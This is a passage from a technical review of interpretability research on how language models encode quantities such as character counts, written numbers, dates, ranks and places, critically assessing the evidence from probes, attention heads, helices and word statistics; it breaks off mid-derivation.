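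It would help to know what the probe predicted after the replacement. If it usually predicted the new token's value, the three directions would hold most of the code, but if its predictions were scattered, the replacement may only have damaged the activation. Bassi and Tomar describe the patching as causal confirmation in the abstract they submitted to ICML, but the paper makes no such claim about the model's output.

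### Their twist score measures something else

In Claude, a boundary head's "twist" aligns two curves, one for character count and one for line width. Bassi and Tomar use the word for a different measurement, which involves only one curve. They calculate the distance between the averages for every pair of values, first in the residual stream and then after a head's query matrix has transformed them. The score is

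twist = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the two sets of distances. A head that leaves the relative distances alone scores 0.

The original twist could therefore score 0. In the simple case where counts lie on a circle, a boundary head only rotates them. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so r is 1. Real query matrices also stretch and flatten the curve, but the score can't detect the shift that makes the comparison possible.

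Bassi and Tomar's highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. For bracket depth, no head in any model scored above about 0.13, and they infer that the heads only read an existing code. For table rows, the highest scores were between 0.14 and 0.24.

An outlier could explain the high score in Qwen. Suppose the six indentation levels lie in order, one unit apart, along one direction, but level 0 is also 100 units away along another. A head that discards the second direction and leaves the first unchanged would score 0.61 without building or rotating anything. If the head kept the outlier, the large distances would dominate both sets of distances and the score would be close to 0.

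Bassi and Tomar also found higher scores throughout Qwen's heads, not just in a few specialised ones. An outlier in the residual stream would have this effect because all the heads in a layer receive the same averages. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to token position, might be responsible. The Gemma 2 models also use rotary encoding, so it alone can't explain the difference.

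Their third measure, ordinality, measures how well a head preserves the order of the values along the first component of its transformed averages. It is an absolute rank correlation, so 1 means perfect order in either direction. Qwen's strongest heads for indentation scored at least 0.77, which Bassi and Tomar take as a sign of the same behaviour that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. But six values in random order score that high about one time in ten. The head in the example above would score 1 for passing on an order that already existed.

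### Do the layout tasks share features or heads?

The four features that several tasks share in Gemma-2-2B mainly detect the value zero, and one of them is the depth-0 detector from the bracket task. They can't respond only to the first token of a text, because Bassi and Tomar kept only features that were active on more than 5% of tokens, and the first token is 0.4% of a 256-token text. The model could still use a shared signal for the start of a row or block as a reference point for counting.

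Bassi and Tomar ranked heads by twist score for each task, and no head in any model was in the top 20 for all four. This is just as hard to interpret, because unrelated lists would give the same result. Four random lists of 20 from Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads would have an average of about 0.02 heads in common.

The lists of attention heads for some pairs of tasks overlapped more than random lists would. But the score picks out heads that distort distances, so an outlier at zero in both tasks could put the same heads on both lists.

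## How do models encode the value of written numbers?

Bassi and Tomar's fourth task concerned the size of written numbers, and it was the only one in which they found no orderly code. Other researchers have found very regular codes for numbers, but they disagree about whether a model stores a number as a set of waves, a point on a helix, or a position on a compressed number line.

Part of the disagreement comes from numbers having different uses. Adding 36 and 59 requires exact values, while judging whether a salary is high requires only a rough one. Written numbers also differ from character counts because their digits give the value directly. The model has to combine several tokens to get the value only if the tokeniser splits the number.

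### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Llama 3's vocabulary has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so the model's lookup table holds one vector e(n) for each. A Fourier transform shows at which intervals these vectors repeat:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

Here N is the number of vectors and ν is the frequency. A spike at ν = 1/10 means that something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many transformers. These periods suit a decimal system, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate.

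A spike by itself is weak evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same spikes in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The spikes even appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. They scored the probes by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. Probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96% for remainders after division by 2 and 85% for division by 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, scored no better than chance, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

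A simplified code shows how this can happen. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is the number of complete tens, and store it as

e(n) = r + B · m

The averages for consecutive last digits differ by 1 whatever B is, so the spike stays the same. If B is 0.001, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. If B is 1, then 7, 16 and 25 all fall on the same point, so the last digit can't be recovered from it.

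The training text determines whether probes can read the remainders. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the spikes remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Limiting each training sequence to two numbers also made remainders after division by 5 and 10 much harder to read. Released language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters scored almost perfectly on the test, so they have a usable periodic code.

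### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked whether models use these waves. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and described the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The formula combines one linear direction and four circles into a generalised helix.

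To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with an approximation of the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. Copying the whole activation raised the score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial in the number's value. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

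The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the principal components. It also did worse than the principal components on division by 5 with the remainder dropped. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may use additional structure for these tasks.

They propose that models add by rotating the circles, which follows from the identity

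cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers.

Claude's boundary heads also rotate a code, but each head's weights fix the angle of rotation. Adding b requires a rotation that depends on b, which no single linear map can provide. Finding a curved code for numbers would therefore not show that a model reuses the computation from line breaking.

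Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, isolates the periodic part of this process. Earlier work described two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza", that small networks seemed to use. To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour dial, the Clock method rotates 8 o'clock by six hours to reach 2 o'clock. The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives the direction of 7 o'clock, then doubles that angle to reach 14, which is also 2 o'clock.

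However, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of these circuits and found that both kinds of network learn geometrically equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. This result came from studying all the neurons of a representation together. Differences between individual neurons can therefore misleadingly suggest that two networks use different codes.

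### Closer to grid cells than to place cells

The helix can place distant numbers closer together than neighbouring ones. If its four circles had equal weight and the straight direction were absent, the similarity between two numbers d apart would be

K(d) = (cos(2πd/100) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/5) + cos πd) / 4

| Number compared with 42 | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 43 | 0.28 |
| 47 | −0.01 |
| 52 | 0.95 |
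| 92 | 0.50 |

Here 52 is a much closer match to 42 than 43 is, because it shares the last digit. In a place-like code, 43 would be the closest match. This contrast is weaker in GPT-J, where the slower waves are larger and the straight direction also separates the numbers. Still, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the distances and similarities between numbers vary periodically, as expected of a grid-cell-like code.

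Grid cells gain range by combining spacings whose joint pattern takes a long time to repeat. By contrast, the joint pattern of periods 2, 5 and 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it identifies only the last digit. In the helix, the straight direction and the wave of period 100 distinguish 42 from 52.

That slow wave makes only one turn between 0 and 99, so within this range it isn't periodic at all. A unit with the activity

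u(a) = max(0, cos(2π(a − 36)/100) − cos 36°)

would respond to numbers between 26 and 46 and to nothing else from 0 to 99. The helix can therefore supply place-like units for rough size alongside the periodic code for the last digit. The evidence for this particular period is less secure than for the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of slow waves and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

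### The same waves in different model families

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For each model, the researchers measured the similarity between every pair of number vectors. These similarity patterns agreed across models more closely than the patterns for 1,000 other tokens, although some Phi models matched the others less well.

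The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, but Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect. The models' much lower agreement on the strongest frequencies for other tokens is better evidence.

They also built a probe from sine waves, with a learned frequency, height and offset for each wave. In nearly every layer tested, it decoded the exact value of numbers in ordinary sentences with more than 80% accuracy, including numbers absent from its training data. A probe trained on all but one layer usually decoded numbers from the remaining layer almost perfectly, unless that layer was the first or last. Each model therefore keeps much the same number code through most of its layers.

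The number code differs from the character-count code in having strong, fast waves, especially those that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Both codes are sums of waves, so a sine-wave probe with adjustable frequencies could probably read the character-count code too. A successful probe alone therefore doesn't show that a code is periodic over short distances.

When a model made an arithmetic error, Štefánik and colleagues also moved its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the layer. The result shows that the models can use this pattern to produce an answer. It doesn't show that more regular waves would help them calculate the answer, because the researchers supplied it.

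*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that OLMo 2 32B deviates from this pattern.

### A compressed number line

The results change when experiments compare numbers of very different sizes. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested groups of numbers from 1 to 20 and close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt contained three numbers set equal to themselves (as in "7=7"), followed by the number under study and an equals sign. The researchers recorded the activation at the final equals sign, projected the activations onto their first principal component, and measured the gaps between the group averages.

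Their index β is the ratio of each gap to the one before it. On an evenly spaced number line, the gap between 100 and 1,000 is ten times the gap between 10 and 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line the gaps are equal, so β is 1. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same token length as the numbers. The order scores below are rank correlations, so 1 means perfect order.

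| Model | Order, numbers | β, numbers | Order, letters | β, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models put the numbers in nearly the right order, with spacing that is roughly logarithmic or more compressed. But in Pythia, the letter strings gave almost the same result as the numbers. A number's logarithm is close to its digit count, so the apparent number line in Pythia could reflect length rather than value. GPT-2 Large is a more convincing case because its letter strings had almost no order.

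The amount of compression also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used the direction that best predicted a number's value, β ranged from 1.15 to 4.65 in five models and reached 14.87 in Mistral. On their scale, any value below 10 indicates some compression, so the five models show it here too, although the researchers conclude that only principal components reveal systematic compression. With a β of 2, for example, position grows as roughly the 0.3 power of the number, which is milder than a logarithm but far from even spacing.

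*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) separates a number's value from its digit count more directly. The logarithm of the value explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between representations, while the digit count explained 8% to 15%. The study's plan called for a test for waves only if simple curves fitted very poorly (R² below 0.20). Every fit exceeded 0.68, so the study never ran the test. A smooth curve can fit this well even if smaller waves run along it.

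The compressed line and the waves are therefore compatible. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 1,000,000, the step from 42 to 43 covers only 0.17% of the length. This code represents size well, but exact arithmetic needs a more precise code for the last digit.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough code and a precise code when it adds. The rough code is the best candidate for a place-like code for written numbers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two main pathways to the answer.

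On the rough route, a feature for adding a number near 57 helps activate one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature then activates features for a sum near 92. On the precise route, features for the final 6 and the final 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates another feature for sums that end in 5.

Suppose the rough route narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 87 to 96, a band around 92. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, and here only 95 ends in 5. The rough estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. But if it fell to 90, the band would run from 85 to 94, and the same last digit would give 85. An error in the rough route should therefore often change the answer by exactly ten.

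The lookup step is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is active when its input is positive, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together contain the same four contributions, so their combined total is also positive, and the feature must be active for at least one of them. A feature therefore cannot respond only to sums of 5 in a single step. The model first has to detect particular pairs of numbers or digits, then combine them.

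Interventions supported the idea that there are two routes. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, Claude answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Suppressing the rough features for the two numbers disrupted the estimate of the sum but didn't affect the last-digit route. When the researchers reversed the lookup feature's activity, Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, so the rough route is precise enough to pick out one number with a given last digit.

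These rough features respond to limited ranges of numbers or sums, as place cells do to positions. But a few features on one attribution graph don't show that the ranges overlap and cover the whole scale. Tuning curves for all the rough features from 0 to 99 would show whether they do. Some of Claude's other number features respond to the written digits rather than the value. For example, a feature for two-digit numbers that start with 9 responds to 90 but not 89.

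The model also clearly reuses its addition features in different kinds of text, but it reuses them for arithmetic. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model can calculate the year by adding the volume number to a founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

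### Neurons that respond to ranges and remainders

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules carried out by particular neurons. Some neurons respond when a number or a result falls in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder after division. Claude's features for rough values and for last digits match this description well.

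A neuron that responds to one range of results is better evidence of a real place-like unit than one of Claude's features is, because a sparse dictionary can't have created the neuron's range. Researchers would still have to show that such neurons together cover the scale.

Kantamneni and Tegmark later tested how well waves describe such neurons. When they fixed all but 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons (about 1% of the total) at their average activity, the model could complete 80% of the prompts. They then described the input to each of the 4,587 neurons with straight-line terms and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance that these neurons had given it.

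The wave and heuristic accounts overlap. For numbers from 0 to 99, a slow wave passed through a threshold can produce a neuron that responds to a single range, and a fast wave can produce one that responds to numbers with a particular remainder. The heuristics therefore describe when neurons respond to the waves they receive as input. Neither account is complete, since the approximations lost about a quarter of the performance.

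### No order in the orders of magnitude

Bassi and Tomar's negative result is for a much coarser quantity, order of magnitude. They gave numbers in 5,000 web texts labels from 0 to 8, with 0 for 1 to 9, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on. They used the same three models and methods as in their layout tasks, except that the probes predicted the label as a continuous value.

The averages for the nine labels needed four or five principal components to capture 90% of the variance, and they showed no clear order when plotted. Up to 12 of the 20 features that varied most across the labels were selective, but none rose or fell steadily. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most distorted the distances between the averages did not keep the averages in order either. Their ordinality scores were at most 0.23, below the average of about 0.28 for nine values in random order.

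The number of components is consistent with order. For nine points on a random path, the first component would capture 62% of the variance, and four would be needed to reach 90%. Bassi and Tomar's first component captured 40% to 62%. The stronger evidence against order is that the averages looked disordered, since on a random path the first component would run steadily from one end to the other.

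A place-like code would also consist mostly of features that neither rise nor fall steadily. For example, a feature that peaks at thousands should be weaker for both hundreds and millions. Steady features would suggest that the model encodes value along a single line, so their absence is evidence against a linear code. It is also slightly surprising for a place-like code, which should have a few features that peak at the lowest or highest label and therefore change in only one direction. The main evidence against a place-like code is that Bassi and Tomar describe the tuning curves as erratic, whereas such a code should produce curves with a single peak.

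How the models tokenize numbers may explain part of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B gives each digit its own token. When the model processes the 4 in 4,827, it can't yet distinguish 4 from 48 or 4,827. If the labelled tokens included first digits, the average for thousands would include activations from before the model had processed enough digits to determine the number's size. At the last digit of a whole number, the label is one less than the number of digits so far. Testing only that token would turn the task into a short count, much closer to counting characters.

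Coarse labels could hide either of the codes that Claude and GPT-J seem to use. The label 1 covers the 90 numbers from 10 to 99, so a feature for numbers near 36 would be active for only part of that range. If all 90 were equally common, each last digit would appear equally often, and the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 would cancel out in the average. Many four-digit numbers in real text are years, so the average for thousands may reflect dates more than size.

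Overfitting explains less, because it affects only the probes and can't account for the disorder in the averages and tuning curves. The probes had an R² above 0.93 on their training data but at best 0.54 to 0.69 on new data, and in deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B the test value fell below zero, so they provide little evidence about how the model represents size. A better test would use whole numbers from 1 to 999 in equal proportions, label them with their exact values, and record only at the token that completes each number.

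### One number code or several?

Hu and colleagues studied whether models represent a number in the same way when it is used for different purposes. They placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and properties such as evenness. They analysed BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics.

The numbers were arranged very similarly across tasks, which is good evidence for a common shape. When Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled one arrangement to fit another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

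The directions mostly differed between tasks. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main components for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another, though they captured 36% to 42% for closely related tasks, such as naming the number before and the number after. A more flexible comparison, based on matching linear combinations in the two tasks, gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs. The rotation test is more convincing because it is stricter.

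The model also encoded different properties of the same number along different directions. The direction that separated odd from even numbers was at 88.8° to the direction for size, so the two were almost independent. The direction that separated prime from composite numbers was at 68.8° to the direction for size, so it overlapped more with size, perhaps because composite numbers become more common as numbers grow.

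These results favour a shared shape that the model expresses in different directions for different tasks. But the study covers only the numbers 1 to 9, which are too few to show whether that shape is place-like, because a wave of period 10 doesn't complete a cycle in that range.

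## How do models encode dates, ranks, places and quantities inferred from context?

The digits of a written number give its value, but a model has to learn from other text that July follows June and that "enormous" exceeds "large". Some quantities, such as the average of a list of numbers in a prompt, are not written in the text. Researchers have found curves, circles or lines in models' activations for all of these, though word statistics alone can explain many of the shapes. There is much less evidence for units that each respond to a limited range of values, with overlap between the ranges.

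### Curves for years, dates and colours

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined how models represent years, dates and colours. To study years, they used activations from GPT-2 small on the tokens for 1900 to 1999, filtered through a sparse autoencoder. For dates and colours, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. When projected onto three principal components, the years lie on an open curve that bends through all three dimensions, while the dates and the colours form loops. The colours follow the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

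The position of a year along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the year itself. To find out whether the spacing is even as well, Modell and colleagues measured distances along the curve. Two vectors u and v of length one satisfy

|u − v|² = 2 · (1 − cosine similarity)

If the similarity between values a small distance d apart is about 1 − c·d², then the distance between their representations, |u − v|, is about d·√(2c). Short steps along the curve are therefore proportional to steps in the quantity, however much the curve bends. Dates fitted this relationship well, with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted it less well.

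GPT-2's representations of years did not match an evenly spaced timeline, because recent years were too far apart. The fit became almost perfect (0.99) when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. GPT-2's resolution for years therefore falls with distance from the present, rather than with the size of the number as it does for character counts and written numbers.

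Modell and colleagues also propose a reason for the bends that doesn't depend on telling neighbouring values apart. The next layer reads the curve through weighted sums, which can recover little more than the year from a flat arc. If the curve winds through more dimensions, the sums can also produce more complicated functions of the year, such as one that is high in the 1940s and low before and after.

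### Do single units cover limited ranges?

A curve doesn't show that a model has place-cell-like units. Modell and colleagues plotted no tuning curves and only conjecture that a sparse autoencoder would learn directions that trace the curve.

The closest evidence comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who plotted the ten most relevant features for years in each of their dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Many features rise and fall smoothly over a limited range of years, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Some carry information about the decade, and others peak every ten years. In these dictionaries, the code for years is therefore partly place-like and partly periodic.

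Tokenisation could explain both kinds of feature more simply. Llama 3 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", so a feature for the 1980s could be detecting "198", and a feature that activates every ten years could be detecting "7". Testing the features on descriptions without digits would distinguish the two explanations. If a feature for the 1980s also responds to "the year the Berlin Wall fell", it represents time and not only a token.

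The ranges also depend partly on the dictionary's design, and nobody has yet shown that individual neurons divide up the calendar this way.

### The question can change the shape

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several possible shapes for the same activations. Their method starts from a shape, such as a circle, a logarithmic line or a set of separate clusters. The shape fixes an ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every two values. The researchers then fit a linear map W that takes the activations into three dimensions and matches these distances as closely as possible. On new examples, the remaining error is

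S = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

which is zero for a perfect match.

Each prompt described three people doing something at different times, then ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, a circle fitted dates best, and a logarithmic line fitted durations and frequencies best. The logarithmic result is uncertain because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically, as Tiblias and colleagues point out. Scores for different shapes were often close, and it took many repetitions to identify the best fit.

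The best-fitting geometry depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the model's representations of the dates at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle, although the sentences about the three people had not changed. Researchers testing for reuse therefore have to specify the model's task and the token at which they read the activations.

The circle is poorly suited to the question of who went first, although Tiblias and colleagues regard each shape as suited to its question. It places 1 January next to 31 December, which for this question are as far apart as two dates can be. The model may have carried over a shape it had learned for calendar dates in general.

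A general linear map can also impose a circle on the dates used to fit it. Randomised labels gave much worse fits, which is evidence against simple overfitting, but leaving whole months out of the fit would be a stricter test.

To test whether the models use these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to them at the tokens for the time, in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in these subspaces. The test doesn't show that this information has to be arranged in a circle, since noise would damage any code stored in the same directions.

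An orderly shape didn't guarantee a correct answer either. On the duration questions, four of the five instruction-tuned models scored below one in three, the rate expected from guessing among three names.

### How word statistics produce a circle

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to how often words occur together. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which a simple model learns from a table with one row and one column per word. For words i and j, the entry is

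M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ · (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i)P(j) is what this probability would be if the words were unrelated. The table's entry for a pair of words is 0 if they appear near each other as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often. Training gives each word a vector so that the inner products between vectors match the table as closely as possible.

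The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance, near the neighbouring seasons exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. The table is

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

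Two dimensions are enough to reproduce it exactly, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the model has learned only which words occur together.

The same argument applies to the twelve months. If the table entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the table has the same pattern as the one for character counts on a circle, so its principal components are again sines and cosines. Months that are close in the calendar tend to occur together, so the wave with one cycle per year is the largest, and it places the months on a circle. The next wave, with two cycles per year, bends the circle into a saddle shape.

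Years don't wrap around, so the same assumption gives an open curve.

Real text nearly satisfies the assumption for the months of the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked it on 17 million words of Wikipedia, after separating the month of May from the verb. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in the table. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the main circle and 66° apart on the circle for the faster wave. Even spacing would give 30° and 60°.

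The assumption that the statistics depend only on the interval between two years fits the years in GPT-2 less well. If it held, the years would be spaced nearly evenly along the curve, but Modell and colleagues found that they aren't.

Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in order. The 144 deleted entries are a tiny part of the table, and many other words in it vary with the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding only a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, whereas adding the words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it.

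Karkada and colleagues prove these results for word embeddings only. They found similar shapes in large language models, but those models also use context, which the theory doesn't cover. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

### Similar shapes without shared parts

A word-embedding model is little more than a lookup table, with no attention heads to compare two dates and no earlier character-counting code to adapt. It still produces a circle for months and a rippled curve for years, so a recurring shape is very weak evidence that a language model reuses components or a computation.

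Music is an even clearer case. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occurred close together in 371 Bach chorales. The counts depended mostly on the musical relation between two chords, and hardly changed when the researchers shifted every chord by the same interval or turned the chords upside down. From this symmetry, the theory predicts that the major and minor chords lie on circles of the same size in the same planes. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Bach's harmony thus has a pattern with much the same geometry as the calendar, although no common mechanism connects them.

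Character counts can't get their shape in quite this way. No word stands for "42 characters since the last newline", so a table of which words occur near each other can't include it, and Claude has to compute the count from token lengths. The calendar code and the count code could have similar shapes for different reasons. The calendar code's shape would come from patterns in text, while the count code's would come from the need to separate many counts in few dimensions.

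Interventions are needed to show that a model uses the same parts for different tasks. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues showed that the model uses some of the same neurons for weekdays, months and hours as for ordinary addition. Nobody has shown that weekdays, months or hours share parts with line breaking.

### Ranks

Models can encode some orderings along a line rather than a curve. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ranking of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on items further apart. As the models learned to answer these new comparisons, the items' embeddings moved towards a line in the order of the ranking. For 15 items, position along the line correlated with rank at 0.96. The models were also more confident when comparing items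 far apart in the ranking than close ones, as people and animals are.

Singh explains the line with a simplified model. Suppose the network compares items by their scores s along one direction, and each score must exceed the one before it by at least γ. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that satisfy this. Any part of a vector outside the chosen direction adds length without helping, so it shrinks to zero. For N items numbered from 0, the best scores are

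sᵢ = γ · (i − (N − 1)/2)

For five items and γ = 1, these are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

In the trained models, the items at the two ends lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to each end item having only one neighbour, but the simplified model already includes that fact and still gives equal spacing, so the cause must be something else.

A straight line is enough to decide which of two items ranks higher, because the network needs only the sign of a difference. It isn't enough for line breaking, where a boundary head needs a score that peaks when the count is a fixed distance below the limit. Whether a model represents a quantity along a curve may therefore depend on how it uses the quantity, as well as on the number of values.

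Singh then looked for the same structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the months, and adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits' positions along the second principal component correlated with their numerical order at 0.81, while 0 lay far from the other digits along the first component. The size adjectives also fell roughly into order. The months had a correlation of only 0.41, and Singh infers that they form a cycle.

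A weak fit to a line is poor evidence for a cycle, because months in no order would also fit badly. If twelve evenly spaced points form a circle in the first two components, at least one of those components has a correlation of 0.56 or more with calendar order. So if 0.41 is the best value among the leading components, the months don't form a clean circle in the first two. Direct plots from other models are much better evidence that months lie on a circle.

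Singh also trained a linear probe for each of the three orderings. The cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.2 at every layer, so Qwen doesn't seem to have a general direction for "more". But Singh trained each probe on only about a dozen vectors in 1,536 dimensions, where many different directions fit equally well, so two probes could miss a direction that both orderings share. Testing whether the probe for sizes also puts the digits in order would be more informative.

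### Places on Earth and in the sky

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark showed that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues found that the main components for the 48 contiguous US states vary across the map in slow, smooth waves, in both language models and word embeddings. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate latitude or longitude, so, as with character counts, a linear probe can work even if the model doesn't store the two coordinates along straight lines.

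Tiblias and colleagues compared flat and curved maps for cities around the world. A sphere fitted best in all three models they tested, by a small margin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the error S was about 0.10 for the sphere and 0.12 for the next best shape.

Earlier work had also found that language models represent stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found additional structure in five of seven language models. The components came in groups that match spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The lowest-frequency group has three components and forms the sphere itself, and the next two groups have five and seven. The first three groups therefore take 15 dimensions, compared with six for the first three frequencies on a circle, so fine resolution takes more dimensions for places than for dates.

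Word statistics can also account for part of this map. Storan and colleagues made embeddings from only four astronomy books, and the objects' positions matched the real sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

None of this work plots how individual features or neurons respond across a map, so it is still unknown whether language models contain anything like a place cell for actual places.

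### Quantities that no word names

The average of a list of numbers is more like a character count than a date is, because the model has to work it out from many tokens. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama-3.2-1B received long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one followed the same distribution, with about the right mean and spread.

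The activations formed one curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 and another, perpendicular to it, as the spread changed. A classifier could distinguish nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the lowest layer and 0.99 at the highest. The classifier's outputs cover the range in overlapping stretches because the researchers trained them to, so they aren't evidence that the model itself has units with limited ranges.

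The curves also show how the model's predictions respond to a change in the input. When the mean of the input numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000, the predicted mean adapted quickly. The predicted spread first widened, consistent with greater uncertainty, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

The model might inherit this geometry from its code for written numbers. Suppose the number code contains a wave with period T, and an attention head averages it over the list. For numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is

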